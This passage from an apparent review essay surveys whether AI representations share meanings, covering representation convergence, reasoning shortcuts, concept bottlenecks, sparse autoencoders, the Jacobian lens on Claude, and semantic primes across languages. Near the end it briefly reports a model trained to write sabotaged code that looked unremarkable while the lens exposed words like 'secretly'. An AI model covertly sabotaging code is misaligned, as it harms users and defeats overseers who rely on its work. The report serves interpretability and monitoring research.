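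Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, imagine a world with a finite number of hidden states. A camera turns each state into a photograph, and a writer turns each state into a caption. They prove that an image encoder and a text encoder, trained separately, end up with the same vectors up to one rotation (or reflection) if three things hold:

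- no two states give the same photograph or the same caption
- the positive pairs link the same states, equally often, for photographs as for captions
- the training problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations

If each photograph and each caption belongs to exactly one state, we can rewrite both training problems in terms of states. They are then the same problem, so they have the same solution.

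Whether the best solution is unique depends on the pairs. For example, a kitchen might have four equally common states: cup on the table, cup in someone's hand, kettle off and kettle boiling. A state's partner in a positive pair might be the same state 60 per cent of the time, the other state of the same object 30 per cent of the time, and each state of the other object 5 per cent of the time. An encoder with one axis then does best by giving both cup states 1 and both kettle states −1, or the reverse. This gives an average squared distance within pairs of 0.4, compared with 1.4 for an axis that separates the two cup states.

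With two axes the solution is no longer unique, because separating the cup states and separating the kettle states each add 1.4 to the training loss. The image encoder might use its second axis for the cup while the text encoder uses it for the kettle, and no rotation would make them match. With three axes both encoders can represent both distinctions, so their representations again match up to rotation. In general, the solution is unique only if the last distinction an encoder has room for adds clearly less to the loss than the first one it leaves out. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness under this condition for one way of keeping vectors spread out, but have to assume it for the method in their experiments.

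The assumption about photographs and captions is the least realistic. Two states that differ only in pose, with the cup's handle pointing left in one and right in the other, give different photographs but the same caption, "a cup on a table". The caption therefore doesn't determine the state, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Leaving pose out of the definition of a state can repair this. Pose then becomes what Balestriero and LeCun call nuisance, a detail that varies in one kind of data independently of the state. They prove that the encoders still agree if each positive pair consists of two separate observations, such as two photographs in which the handle points in unrelated directions. The image encoder then learns to ignore the handle's direction. If each pair is instead two crops of one photograph, as in many image models, the handle points the same way in both. The encoder may then use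 some of its axes to represent pose, and nothing in the text encoder can match those axes.

This repair achieves agreement by discarding whatever captions omit. That can include the position of a cup's handle, which a robot needs to know to pick up the cup. The repair also requires every caption to determine the remaining state completely. A caption of just "a kitchen" would not do so, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real captions cover only part of a scene.

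Matching pairs are also a demanding requirement, because someone has to know which texts describe the same scene. In one dataset, people had written five captions for each photograph. In the largest, each web image had its original text and two descriptions from an image captioner, which itself relied on a network trained on matched pictures and text. When a paraphrase of the original text replaced the captioner's descriptions, the text encoder's neighbour overlap with the vision model DINOv2 was 0.060 instead of 0.107. The shared structure therefore depends on what people or other models had already treated as the same scene.

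The experiments support the claim that the choice of pairs matters. Balestriero and LeCun trained the same text network in three ways on the texts of 940 million images, and measured its overlap with DINOv2 on the 1,024 pictures and captions of the 2024 study. The overlap was 0.184 when the pairs were different texts about one image, 0.111 with next-word prediction, and 0.088 when the pairs were two damaged copies of one text. The best of the much larger language models they tested reached 0.154. One of the four runs that paired different texts about one image reached only 0.121, after a change in one setting.

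Even an overlap of 0.184 is low, and it comes from a collection small enough for Koepke's objection to apply. In a smaller experiment with human captions, the average cosine between a photograph's rotated vector and its caption's vector was about 0.3, well below what Dar found between text models. Balestriero and LeCun say none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

Some evidence suggests that a rotation is the right kind of map. One experiment compared several maps between images and text, each fitted on the same collection of 30,000 photographs and used to write captions. An unrestricted linear map did slightly better than a rotation on new pictures from that collection (0.531 against 0.504 on a standard captioning score) but much worse on pictures from another (0.635 against 0.802). We would expect this if the spaces differed by a rotation, but the rotation may also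 have done better on the second collection because it has less freedom to fit the quirks of the first.

### Variables that many parts of the world reveal

We may not need vectors to agree. Two people can understand each other when one says "the water is hot" without having similar neurons, as long as something in one person's model of the world corresponds to something in the other's. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell give conditions under which such a correspondence must exist.

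A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Imagine a large pot of water with a hundred thermometers in it, each typically wrong by about one degree. The readings rise and fall together, and the temperature of the water explains why. It has two properties that make it a natural latent:

- Mediation: once we know the temperature, the readings are independent. If one thermometer reads high, that tells us nothing further about the others.
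- Redundancy: we can recover the temperature without any particular thermometer. The average of all hundred is typically within about 0.1 degrees of it, and leaving one out makes almost no difference.

Most other variables fail one of these tests. The error of the seventh thermometer is not redundant, because the other 99 contain no information about it. Whether the pot is above 50 degrees is redundant, except very close to 50, but it does not mediate, because among pots above 50 degrees the readings still rise and fall together. The temperature combined with the colour of the pot mediates but is not redundant, because no thermometer measures the colour. The temperature by itself passes both tests, because it explains why the readings agree and contains only information that the readings repeat.

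Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the thermometers but explain the readings with different latent variables. If the first agent's variable is a natural latent, and the second agent's variables also explain why the readings move together, then the first agent's variable is a function of the second agent's. The first agent can know this without examining the second. Wentworth and Lorell show that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

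In the exact case, the proof starts by splitting the thermometers into two groups, each of which is enough to determine the temperature. The two groups are independent given the second agent's variables. A quantity that can be determined from either of two independent groups cannot vary, so the second agent's variables determine the temperature. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

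The theorem establishes only a one-to-one correspondence between agents' representations. One agent could store the temperature in Celsius, another in Fahrenheit, and a third as its cube. Any reversible scrambling of the temperature would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem doesn't fix an origin, a unit or a direction, and differences that are equal in one agent's representation may be unequal in another's.

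Real variables meet the conditions only approximately. An earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, tests the effect of this on a classic dataset of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. They ran a clustering program twice from different starting points and checked how well a flower's cluster in one run determined its cluster in the other. A cluster label carried about 1.57 bits of information, roughly as much as an even three-way choice. The errors in redundancy and in the labels themselves set upper limits on the uncertainty left in one run's label when the other's was known: 0.37 bits for the first run's label and 0.44 bits for the second's. The actual uncertainty was 0.22 bits in both directions, so the labels translated well but not perfectly. The mediation error was zero, but only because the program assumes that measurements are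 independent within a cluster.

The bound shrinks in proportion to the errors, so the theorem is much less fragile than one that holds only when the errors are zero. But it assumed that the two runs predicted new flowers identically. They did not, and the post had no way to allow for the difference. That difference could matter, given what Nielsen and colleagues found about nearly equal predictions, though their construction loses only the geometry and the category labels still translate perfectly.

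The agents must also divide the world into the same parts. An agent that recorded the average of the hundred readings and the differences between them would have the same information, but the temperature would no longer be redundant, because only the average reveals it. In the post, Wentworth is willing to assume that agents agree on which things are near each other in space and time, and therefore on how to split the world into local pieces. This is plausible for robots in a kitchen but less obvious for a model that has only read text.

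If we accept that assumption, natural latents partly explain what makes a property natural, a question Lewis left open. We can tell that a cup holds tea from its colour, smell and weight, but nothing about the cup shows whether it has Putnam's permuted version of that property. The post adds that children learn a word from a handful of examples, so there cannot be many candidate meanings, and natural latents might supply a short list. It also says that cluster labels are far from rich enough for most everyday words.

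### What would fix the axes

The three positive results leave different things free:

| Representation | Main conditions | Still free |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of a next-word model | same predictions, diverse word vectors | any invertible linear map |
| Joint-embedding encoders | lossless views of the same states, matching pairs, unique solution | rotation or reflection |
| Natural latents | same predictions, same division into parts | any one-to-one relabelling |

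The theorems allow different models to share content under conditions that real models meet at best approximately, but none of them determines which way an axis should point.

Interpretability researchers could respond by looking only for structure that stays the same under every reversible change of coordinates, but there is little of it. Suppose one layer of a network sorts five objects into two groups, with three objects in one and two in the other. However we relabel the objects and the groups, the sizes stay three and two. For layers with continuous values, we can still find how many dimensions the information passes through, as when a layer with a thousand inputs depends on only twenty combinations of them. We can also find whether the inputs that give the same output form a line or a loop. But we can't work out from these properties whether a layer represents tea or something else.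 Looking for sparsity doesn't help either, because if any reversible change is allowed, we can always choose coordinates in which a layer looks sparse.

Identifying particular axes requires limiting which changes of coordinates are allowed. The design of many networks does this to some extent, because a non-linear step is applied to each neuron separately, and rotating the axes before that step would change the result. This favours the neurons as axes, but they are the model's own coordinates. If only rotations are allowed, sparsity can help identify the axes, as it did for those fitted to people's odd-one-out choices.

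Researchers could settle the distances by agreeing on a large collection of texts and rescaling each next-word model's text vectors so that they vary equally in every direction over that collection. Under the diversity condition, two models with the same predictions would then differ only by a rotation and a shift, so all their distances would match. But the distances would depend on the collection. A collection of recipes would give different distances than a collection of football reports would.

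Human words can also define the axes. In the proof by Roeder and colleagues, the log ratios of the probabilities of enough word pairs contain everything in f(x) that affects predictions. Someone could choose pairs such as "hot" and "cold" or "tea" and "coffee" and use their log ratios as coordinates. Two models with the same predictions would have the same coordinates, and finding them would require neither anchors nor access to the models' internal states. But these axes describe which word is more likely to come next. After "Drink up, or your tea will go", "cold" is far more likely than "hot", although the tea is still hot.

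## Whether human terms match what a model computes

Word pairs such as "hot" and "cold" give human names to a model's axes, but the model may not use an axis the way people use the words. An engineer who applies a human vocabulary to a particular system still has to check whether the terms mean the same thing there as they do to the people who chose them. Hybrid systems are the easiest place to start because their designers write down the terms in advance.

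### Right answers from inverted concepts

Suppose a hybrid robot has to ring a bell whenever exactly one of two guests has tea. For each guest, a network outputs 1 for "has tea" or 0 for "has no tea". A symbolic rule combines the two outputs with exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is 1. During training, the robot gets feedback only on whether the bell should have rung.

| Who has tea | Intended outputs | Inverted outputs | Ring the bell? |
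|---|---|---|---|
| Neither guest | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no |
| Guest A only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes |
| Guest B only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| Both guests | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no |

Suppose a network should output 1 for guests with tea but outputs 1 for guests without it. With two guests, it still leads to the right answer about whether exactly one has tea, because in that case exactly one also lacks it. More training data would not expose the mistake, since the table already covers every case. But if engineers connect the same network to a new rule, "pour tea for anyone who has none", the robot pours tea into full cups.

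Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut: the system follows its rules and gives correct answers, but its concepts don't have their intended meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count such shortcuts. Let g be the true facts, β the rule that turns facts into an answer, and α a function from the true facts to the network's outputs. Training cannot rule out α if

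β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The intended α leaves the facts unchanged, and any other α that meets the condition is a shortcut. If the robot's network processes both guests together, 16 functions meet the condition, because each of the four situations can be mapped to either of the two situations with the same answer. With three guests and a rule about whether an odd number have tea, 65,536 functions meet it. If the network has to judge each of two guests separately, only two functions remain: the intended one and one that swaps having tea with not having it. A single labelled picture of a guest with tea would be enough to tell them apart.

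### How common shortcuts are, and what removes them

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of hybrid on every combination of inputs in the three-bit version of the problem. All the runs that gave nearly perfect answers had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, between 83 and 100 per cent of the runs with nearly perfect answers had learned one.

The rate fell to zero on both tasks when the researchers forced each concept to depend only on its own part of the input, a property called disentanglement. This remedy may be less general than the three-bit result suggests. Disentanglement is commonly achieved by applying the same network to every part of the input, so that it inverts all the bits or none. Inverting all three bits changes whether the number of ones is odd, which training would penalize, but inverting both bits in a two-bit task does not, so the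 robot with two guests could keep its shortcut.

Disentanglement also failed when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits. The hybrids scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but below 1 on the digits themselves. The researchers tried labelling some of the digits, rewarding the network for keeping enough information to redraw the picture, and penalising it for using only a few digits. No single remedy was enough, and all three together raised the digit score above 95 for two kinds of hybrid but only to 47 for the third.

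Adding a second task worked better. On a small set of digit pairs, hybrids that learned only to add scored close to zero on the digits, while those that learned to add and multiply scored 98 or more. The guest example shows why. If the robot also has to report whether at least one guest has tea, the inverted network gives the wrong answer when nobody does. But a network that processes both guests at once could still confuse guest A with guest B, because neither task treats them differently.

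On real driving scenes described by 21 concepts, one kind of hybrid scored 71 on choosing actions and 39 on identifying the concepts. Labelling the concepts raised the concept score to about 60 and lowered the action score to 68. A car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light will stop correctly even if it confuses the two. But if engineers reuse its network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light, drive on and kill them.

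Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) survey the later research in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* and find many shortcuts in benchmarks, but say it is hard to tell how common they are in real applications. They also point out that a shortcut does no harm if people want only accurate answers that obey the rules, but it does harm explanation, reuse and formal verification. A proof that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true applies to whatever the car's network labels as a pedestrian, so the guaranteed-safe designs described earlier would need a separate check on their concepts.

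The survey traces shortcuts to the rules, the coverage of the training data, the range of functions the network can learn, and what training rewards. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) concentrates on the rules. Exclusive-or permits the inverted reading because exchanging every 0 and 1 leaves its answer unchanged, and the paper attributes shortcuts in general to symmetries of this kind. A logic solver can then list every shortcut, and a second procedure adds constraints until none remain. An engineer could use this to check a task for shortcuts before training begins. But someone has to supply the extra constraints, and they have to be true of the world. Marconato and colleagues still regard finding an effective remedy that does not require extensive labelling as an open problem.

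### Information that leaks past the names

If unlabelled concepts are the problem, one could label all of them, as Pang Wei Koh and colleagues did in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their networks first predict concepts that people have named and labelled, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then use only those predictions to give an answer, such as how severe the arthritis is. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that prediction, and the answer will change accordingly.

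The labels make an inverted concept unlikely, but a concept's output can still carry information beyond its label, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a robot's bottleneck has the concepts "has a handle" and "is clean", and the robot must fetch its owner's favourite cup, which is blue. The network might output 0.97 for "has a handle" on blue cups and 0.93 on other cups with handles. A person would read both numbers as "yes", but the last step of the calculation can magnify the difference and pick out the blue cup.

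Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their bottleneck had just two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The model then had to tell whether other digits were odd or even. Both concepts should be "no" for those digits, which gives no clue to the answer, yet the model did better than chance. Rounding each concept's output to 0 or 1 removes the information hidden in the decimals, but it can also lower accuracy if the list of concepts lacks something the task needs.

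Some designers add unnamed concepts beside the named ones to hold the extra information. Marconato and colleagues included a model of this type in their comparison on driving scenes. It scored 71 on actions and 62 on the named concepts, slightly better on both than their hybrid with labelled concepts. Such a model can predict the named concepts accurately and still base its decisions partly on the unnamed ones.

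Labelling is expensive, so later versions take their concepts from other models. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen et al., 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to generate concepts for each category, and CLIP, the image-and-caption network, to score how well each concept fits each picture. Without human labels, the concepts lose much of their independence in reference. "Has a handle" now stands for whatever CLIP associates with those words, unless people check the scores against real cups.

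Good performance does not show that human terms match what a model computes. Yan and colleagues, in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023), found on eight datasets that a large number of attributes from a language model worked about as well as the same number of random words. This may be because the words act as anchors, as in the relative codes described earlier. A picture's score against a word is its similarity to that anchor, and enough anchors of any kind determine the picture's vector almost completely. The last step can then classify the picture whatever the words mean. Yan and colleagues also found that 32 well-chosen attributes could distinguish 200 species of bird nearly as well as thousands. A short list is easier for people to check and can carry less hidden information.

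### Dictionaries that depend on how they were made

An ordinary transformer has no named concepts, so researchers have to find something in it to name. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* assigns a property to each position in a vector and works out how the transformer's operations preserve, replace or combine these properties. The paper takes the assignment as given, whereas interpretability researchers try to discover one, usually by looking for properties along directions in the vector space instead of at single positions.

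Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a dictionary of directions. It approximates a vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where the d's are the directions and the z's are their strengths. The dictionary often has many more directions than the vector has entries, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the texts or pictures that activate a direction most strongly and give it a name, such as "hot drinks". They call the named directions features.

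Sparse autoencoders are trained under constraints much like those that fixed the axes for people's odd-one-out choices, but the constraints determine the result less fully. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point shared about 30 per cent of their features. An older training method gave more stable results. Most of the odd-one-out axes recurred from run to run, though the two studies used different tests for a match.

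The size of the dictionary also affects whether its entries match what the model computes. Suppose a model represents "hot" as (1, 0), "drink" as (0, 1) and a hot drink as their sum, (1, 1). A small dictionary might contain just "hot" and "drink", and use both at strength 1 to rebuild the sum. A larger one has room for a separate "hot drink" entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71). Training that rewards sparsity favours using this one entry at strength 1.41 over using two, even if the rest of the model handles heat and drinks separately.

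*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) reports this pattern in real dictionaries. An entry for "Einstein" in a large dictionary could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries also contained information that smaller ones missed altogether. So a small dictionary can be incomplete, and the entries of a large one need not be basic units. A person can recognise all these entries, but which concepts the model appears to have depends on the dictionary.

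### Matching one model's dictionary to another's

Features could still be a common vocabulary if researchers trained dictionaries for several models together. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) did this with universal sparse autoencoders, which use one model's features to rebuild another model's vectors for the same picture. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of success at this task: translation, where one model's vector can be rebuilt from the other's features, and concept consistency, where the same numbered entry is active to the same degree in both dictionaries.

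They tested both on three vision models and pictures from ImageNet. Higher scores are better:

| What training rewarded, besides rebuilding each model's own vectors | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both, with every picture paired | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, with 1 picture in 100 paired, plus matching overall distributions | 0.73 | 0.80 |

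The zero in the first row is unsurprising, because nothing makes corresponding entries in two separate dictionaries have the same number. The second row shows that translation can work well even when individual entries don't correspond. Universal sparse autoencoders had the same weakness, scoring 0.73 for translation but 0.44 for consistency. Matching only the overall distributions of the two models' features, with no paired pictures, gave almost no alignment, but using one in every hundred pairs was enough to correct this.

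Dhimoila and colleagues also tested their alignment scores against human judgments. Participants saw the pictures that most activated one entry and chose which of two other sets came from the corresponding entry in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for entries with good alignment scores as for those with poor ones, and 2.75 times as high as without any training for alignment.

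The study provides good evidence that researchers can fit a shared dictionary that people partly recognise. It provides weaker evidence that the models already shared these concepts, because the training rewards agreement and the framework assumes that different models recover the same underlying concepts. The study also does not test whether a model relies on an entry when it produces an answer.

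### Words that change the answer

The strongest evidence that human terms match something a language model uses comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues searched Anthropic's Claude models for internal states that dispose a model to produce a particular word, immediately or later.

If we slightly change the model's state in one of its middle layers, the state in the final layer changes too, and so do the probabilities of the words that follow. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the matrix over many positions in a thousand texts:

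J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = U J h

Here h is the state in the middle layer, h_final is the state in the last layer at the same or a later position, and U is the model's own table for turning final states into word scores. The formula omits a rescaling step before U. Averaging separates a general readiness to produce "tea" from what a particular text requires. The method, called the Jacobian lens, gives each word in the model's vocabulary its own direction in the middle layers.

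The description takes much less work to apply, because nobody has to collect cases with and without tea. But applying it still depends on the model, because someone has to compute J for every layer of every new model.

Claude completes the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but it ranks high in the lens's word scores for the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, Claude answered 6.

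On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54 per cent of trials on the smallest of three models and 70 per cent on the other two. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" direction had worked only because it already contained some trace of "8". Swapping the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

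They also tested whether models use the same direction to answer different questions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answer to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 40 per cent of swaps produced the right new answer, rising to 53 per cent when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Either the models calculate with small numbers in some other way, or their representation of "seven" doesn't lie along the direction for that word.

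Gurnee's swaps change many more answers than Usama and Chang's removals did, and they change them in the way that the word's human meaning predicts. A label that predicts these changes is much better than one that merely correlates with a model's state.

### The part without words

A combination of about 25 word directions typically captured the words that were active at any moment, but never explained more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal states. The rest included grammar and other routine processing. But word directions affected the model's answers more than their share of the variation suggests. The researchers built a separate representation of each unspoken word, such as "spider", and split it into a small part made of word directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part changed 61 per cent of answers. Swapping the remainder changed 28 per cent,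 and only 6 per cent when the researchers held the word directions fixed.

For some tasks, a model barely uses the words that can be read from its internal state. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable in all three tasks, but only the first two outputs depended on it.

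In other cases, the model used information even though the word for it did not appear in the lens. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was, and changing those numbers changed Claude's reply.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the most extensive version of this test, accuracy fell to near zero on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step. Performance barely declined on classifying the mood of a text and picking facts out of a passage. An engineer monitoring a robot might therefore correctly detect "tea" in its internal state even though its well-practised pouring routine doesn't use that representation.

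Another gap is that the lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single unit, so "prompt injection", a hidden instruction planted in a text, appears as two separate words. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and some later ones make no sense either. For describing goals, the most serious gap is that the lens lists words without showing how they relate. "User", "robot", "cup" and "has" could describe either has(user, cup) or has(robot, cup), and the robot has finished its job in only one of these cases.

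Even so, single words can reveal something about a model's aims. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model trained to write sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, its output looked unremarkable, but the lens showed "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of the reply. The lens showed nothing similar in an unmodified model. These words are a useful warning, but a reader can't tell from them what the model is trying to do or to whom.

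Most of this evidence comes from experiments by one company, Anthropic, on its own models. Anthropic has also released code and a demonstration for models that anyone can inspect, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on one of them.

The directions also get their meaning from the model's own use of words. If a model called bowls "cups", the lens would show "cup" for a bowl, and every swap could still work. The experiments show that a model's reasoning and its vocabulary fit together, and people have to check separately that it applies the vocabulary to the right things. (Putnam's permuted interpretations would survive that check too, but they would make no difference to anyone waiting for a cup.)

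### Programs with explicit terms

A symbolic program has none of these hidden directions. Anyone who knows the notation can read contains(cup, tea), and the program applies it exactly as the rules state. The mismatch can only arise where facts enter the program. For example, a sensor might record tea whenever a cup is heavy enough, or a waiter might mark an order as served when it leaves the kitchen rather than when it reaches the table.

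Such errors can have serious consequences even when every term is explicit. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software gave the thrusters' impulse in pound-force seconds, while the navigation team's software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. Each program did its arithmetic correctly, but the figures were wrong by a factor of about 4.45, and the spacecraft came too close to Mars. This gap between figures and facts closes only where a program creates the facts itself, as in the video games that Balyo and colleagues test.

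| | Where the term meets the world | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | at the sensor or keyboard where facts enter | anyone who can compare the record with the cup | a false or differently measured fact under a correct name |
| Hybrid | in the trained network that turns images into symbols | people who label single concepts, since correct answers are not enough | correct answers from wrong concepts, until the rules change |
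| Transformer | in a map that researchers fit or compute after training | researchers who can change internal states and observe the output | a readable term that the action doesn't depend on, or an action that no term covers |

A single kind of test could detect all three failures. People would choose the terms and label real cases, including some where things that usually occur together appear apart, such as an empty cup or tea in a bowl. Researchers would use one set of tasks to map the terms onto each system, then leave the mapping unchanged. On new tasks, they would compare the system's use of each term with the labels, then change one term at a time. They would make each change by editing a fact in a planner, overwriting the network's output in a hybrid, or swapping two directions in a transformer.

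A human term would match what a model computes if the model and people agreed on when it applies about as often as people agree with one another, and if changing the term in the model altered the actions that should depend on it and no others. The robot with the inverted concept would fail the first condition because it would disagree with people about labelled guests. The leaky bottleneck would fail the second because setting "has a handle" to exactly 1 for a white cup would make the robot fetch it as the favourite. Claude would pass on many questions about countries but fail when continuing the Spanish passage.

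A person might fail there too, since fluent speakers rarely think about which language they are using. A household robot probably has to meet a stricter standard. If its owner changes "tea" to "coffee" and the robot keeps pouring tea, it doesn't help much that researchers can read the word "coffee" inside it.

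## Whether people share one space of meanings

An engineer can check a robot's concept of tea against people's labels only if people mostly agree on what tea is. They may disagree because they speak different languages or because they attach different ideas to the same word. A single coordinate system for human meaning needs some meanings that people share despite both kinds of difference, and one group of linguists claims to have found them.

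### Sixty-five words to define the rest

A good definition explains a word in simpler words. Unless definitions go in circles, they must end in words that can't be explained in simpler ones. The Polish linguist Anna Wierzbicka calls the meanings of these words semantic primes, and holds that every language can express the same ones. The primes and the rules for combining them form the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM), which she developed with Cliff Goddard.

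Her list of 1972 had 14 primes. As Wierzbicka (2021) recounts in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, colleagues tested the idea on more and more languages, and the list grew until it reached 65 in 2014. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) gives the English versions, grouped here by subject:

| Subject | Primes |
|---|---|
| People and things | I, you, someone, people, something, body, kind, part |
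| Picking out and counting | this, the same, other, one, two, some, all, much, little |
| Describing | good, bad, big, small, very, more, like |
| Mind and speech | think, know, want, don't want, feel, see, hear, say, words, true |
| Doing and being | do, happen, move, touch, be somewhere, there is, be someone or something, mine, live, die |
| Time | when, now, before, after, a long time, a short time, for some time, moment |
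| Place | where, here, above, below, far, near, side, inside |
| Logic | not, maybe, can, because, if |

NSM linguists define a word by writing a short text in primes that speakers should be able to substitute for the word without changing the meaning. In *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, Goddard (2002) defines "break" this way. By his definition, someone broke a cup if they did something to it, because of this something happened to it, and as a result the cup was afterwards "not one thing any more". This covers dropping the cup and hitting it with a hammer, but not emptying it. He defines an "envious" person as someone who feels something bad because they think something good happened to someone else and not to them, and they want such things too.

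NSM seems well suited to describing goals, since "want", "do" and "happen" are all primes. If the theory is right, "I want you to do something" translates into every language. But "cup" and "tea" are not primes, and definitions may use some complex meanings as ready-made units. Even Wierzbicka's sketch of "knife" relies on "cut" and "sharp". So NSM can express the form of a request more easily than its content. It also doesn't define distances between meanings, which makes it more like a planner's predicates than a space. Goddard accepts that some of its terms, such as "good" and "like", are subjective and vague.

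### Whether every language has the primes

The first large test, published in 1994, covered 39 of the primes in a varied group of languages, only one of them European. The contributors found words or phrases for almost all the primes in almost all the languages. Other linguists have since disputed particular cases, including "know" and "think", "feel" in Nepali, and "one", "two" and "all" in Pirahã, an Amazonian language.

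The hardest case is "part". Ken Hale, who studied Miskitu in Central America, noted that its speakers could define the liver as "a thing of our body", but that "the thing of our stomach" can refer to an intestinal worm. The word for "thing" therefore doesn't distinguish a body part from something living in the body. Hale accepted that all people have the concept of a part, but doubted that every language has a word for it. Wierzbicka replies that a longer context makes the meaning clear, as when someone explains that people's bodies have many "things" and that the liver is one of them.

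This reply makes the theory hard to refute, because a long enough context can give almost any word the required sense. But a common description of meaning may not need a separate word for each prime, as long as Miskitu speakers can express the idea and be understood, even if it takes them a sentence.

Nicholas Evans takes the middle position that languages share a core of primes and each adds some of its own. More generally, Evans and Levinson (2009) argue in *The myth of language universals* that hardly any feature occurs in every language. If Evans is right about the primes, translators could still work from the core, but some definitions would need extra terms for particular languages.

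### Word neighbours in 41 languages

NSM depends on linguists' judgement of what a word means. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) instead measured how people use words. They computed vectors for the words for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using each language's Wikipedia.

For each word, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours among the words in the set and recorded how similar each neighbour was to it. They then found the similarities between the translations of these words in the other language and correlated the two lists. They repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two results. A score of 1 would mean that a word and its translation have the same pattern of neighbours.

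| Meaning | Average alignment across languages |
|---|---|
| Best-aligned words for numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| food | 0.42 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| branch, feather | 0.12 |

These scores look less low beside the result for English compared with itself. Thompson and colleagues compared two sets of English vectors computed from different texts, and the average was only 0.53. The scores for "food" and "dog" are not far below that, but those for "move" and "feather" are far below it.

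Of 21 subject areas, quantity, time and kinship aligned best. The meanings of words in these areas constrain one another. For example, "five" relates to "ten" much as "cinco" relates to "diez", and a few distinctions such as sex and generation organise most words for close relatives. "The house" aligned worst, just below "basic actions and technology" and "motion".

A low alignment score does not always mean that people think differently. "Beautiful" aligns badly with the French "beau", whose nearest neighbours include the words for brother, father and uncle, presumably because "beau-frère" and "beau-père" mean brother-in-law and father-in-law. That is not evidence of what French speakers find beautiful. The scores also correlated only modestly with people's ratings of how well words translate (0.33 for Dutch and English, 0.29 for Japanese and English).

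Thompson and colleagues answer that noise would be random, whereas languages aligned better when they had a more recent common ancestor or when their speakers lived closer together or had more similar cultures. Together these factors accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in alignment. The answer is convincing for food, time, animals and the body, where alignment was most closely related to cultural similarity. It is weakest for motion and basic actions, where they found no reliable relationship, so some of the poor alignment of action words may be due to the method.

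The results therefore differ for states, actions and goals. In a state such as "two cups at four o'clock", the number and the time translate well, but the household object may not. Actions translate worst, since verbs were among the least aligned kinds of word. A description could partly avoid this problem by stating what an action changes, as planners do, instead of naming the action. The study had no category for goals, and the closest ones, emotions and values, ranked in the bottom third for alignment.

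Studies also disagree about which words vary most. Thompson and colleagues found no link between alignment and how concrete a word is, but Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. Across 35 languages, they also found that relations between words vary less within a subject area than between areas. Languages would then agree better on how a cup relates to a mug than on how crockery relates to animals. Image models and text models seem to show the opposite pattern, agreeing with each other broadly but little on detail.

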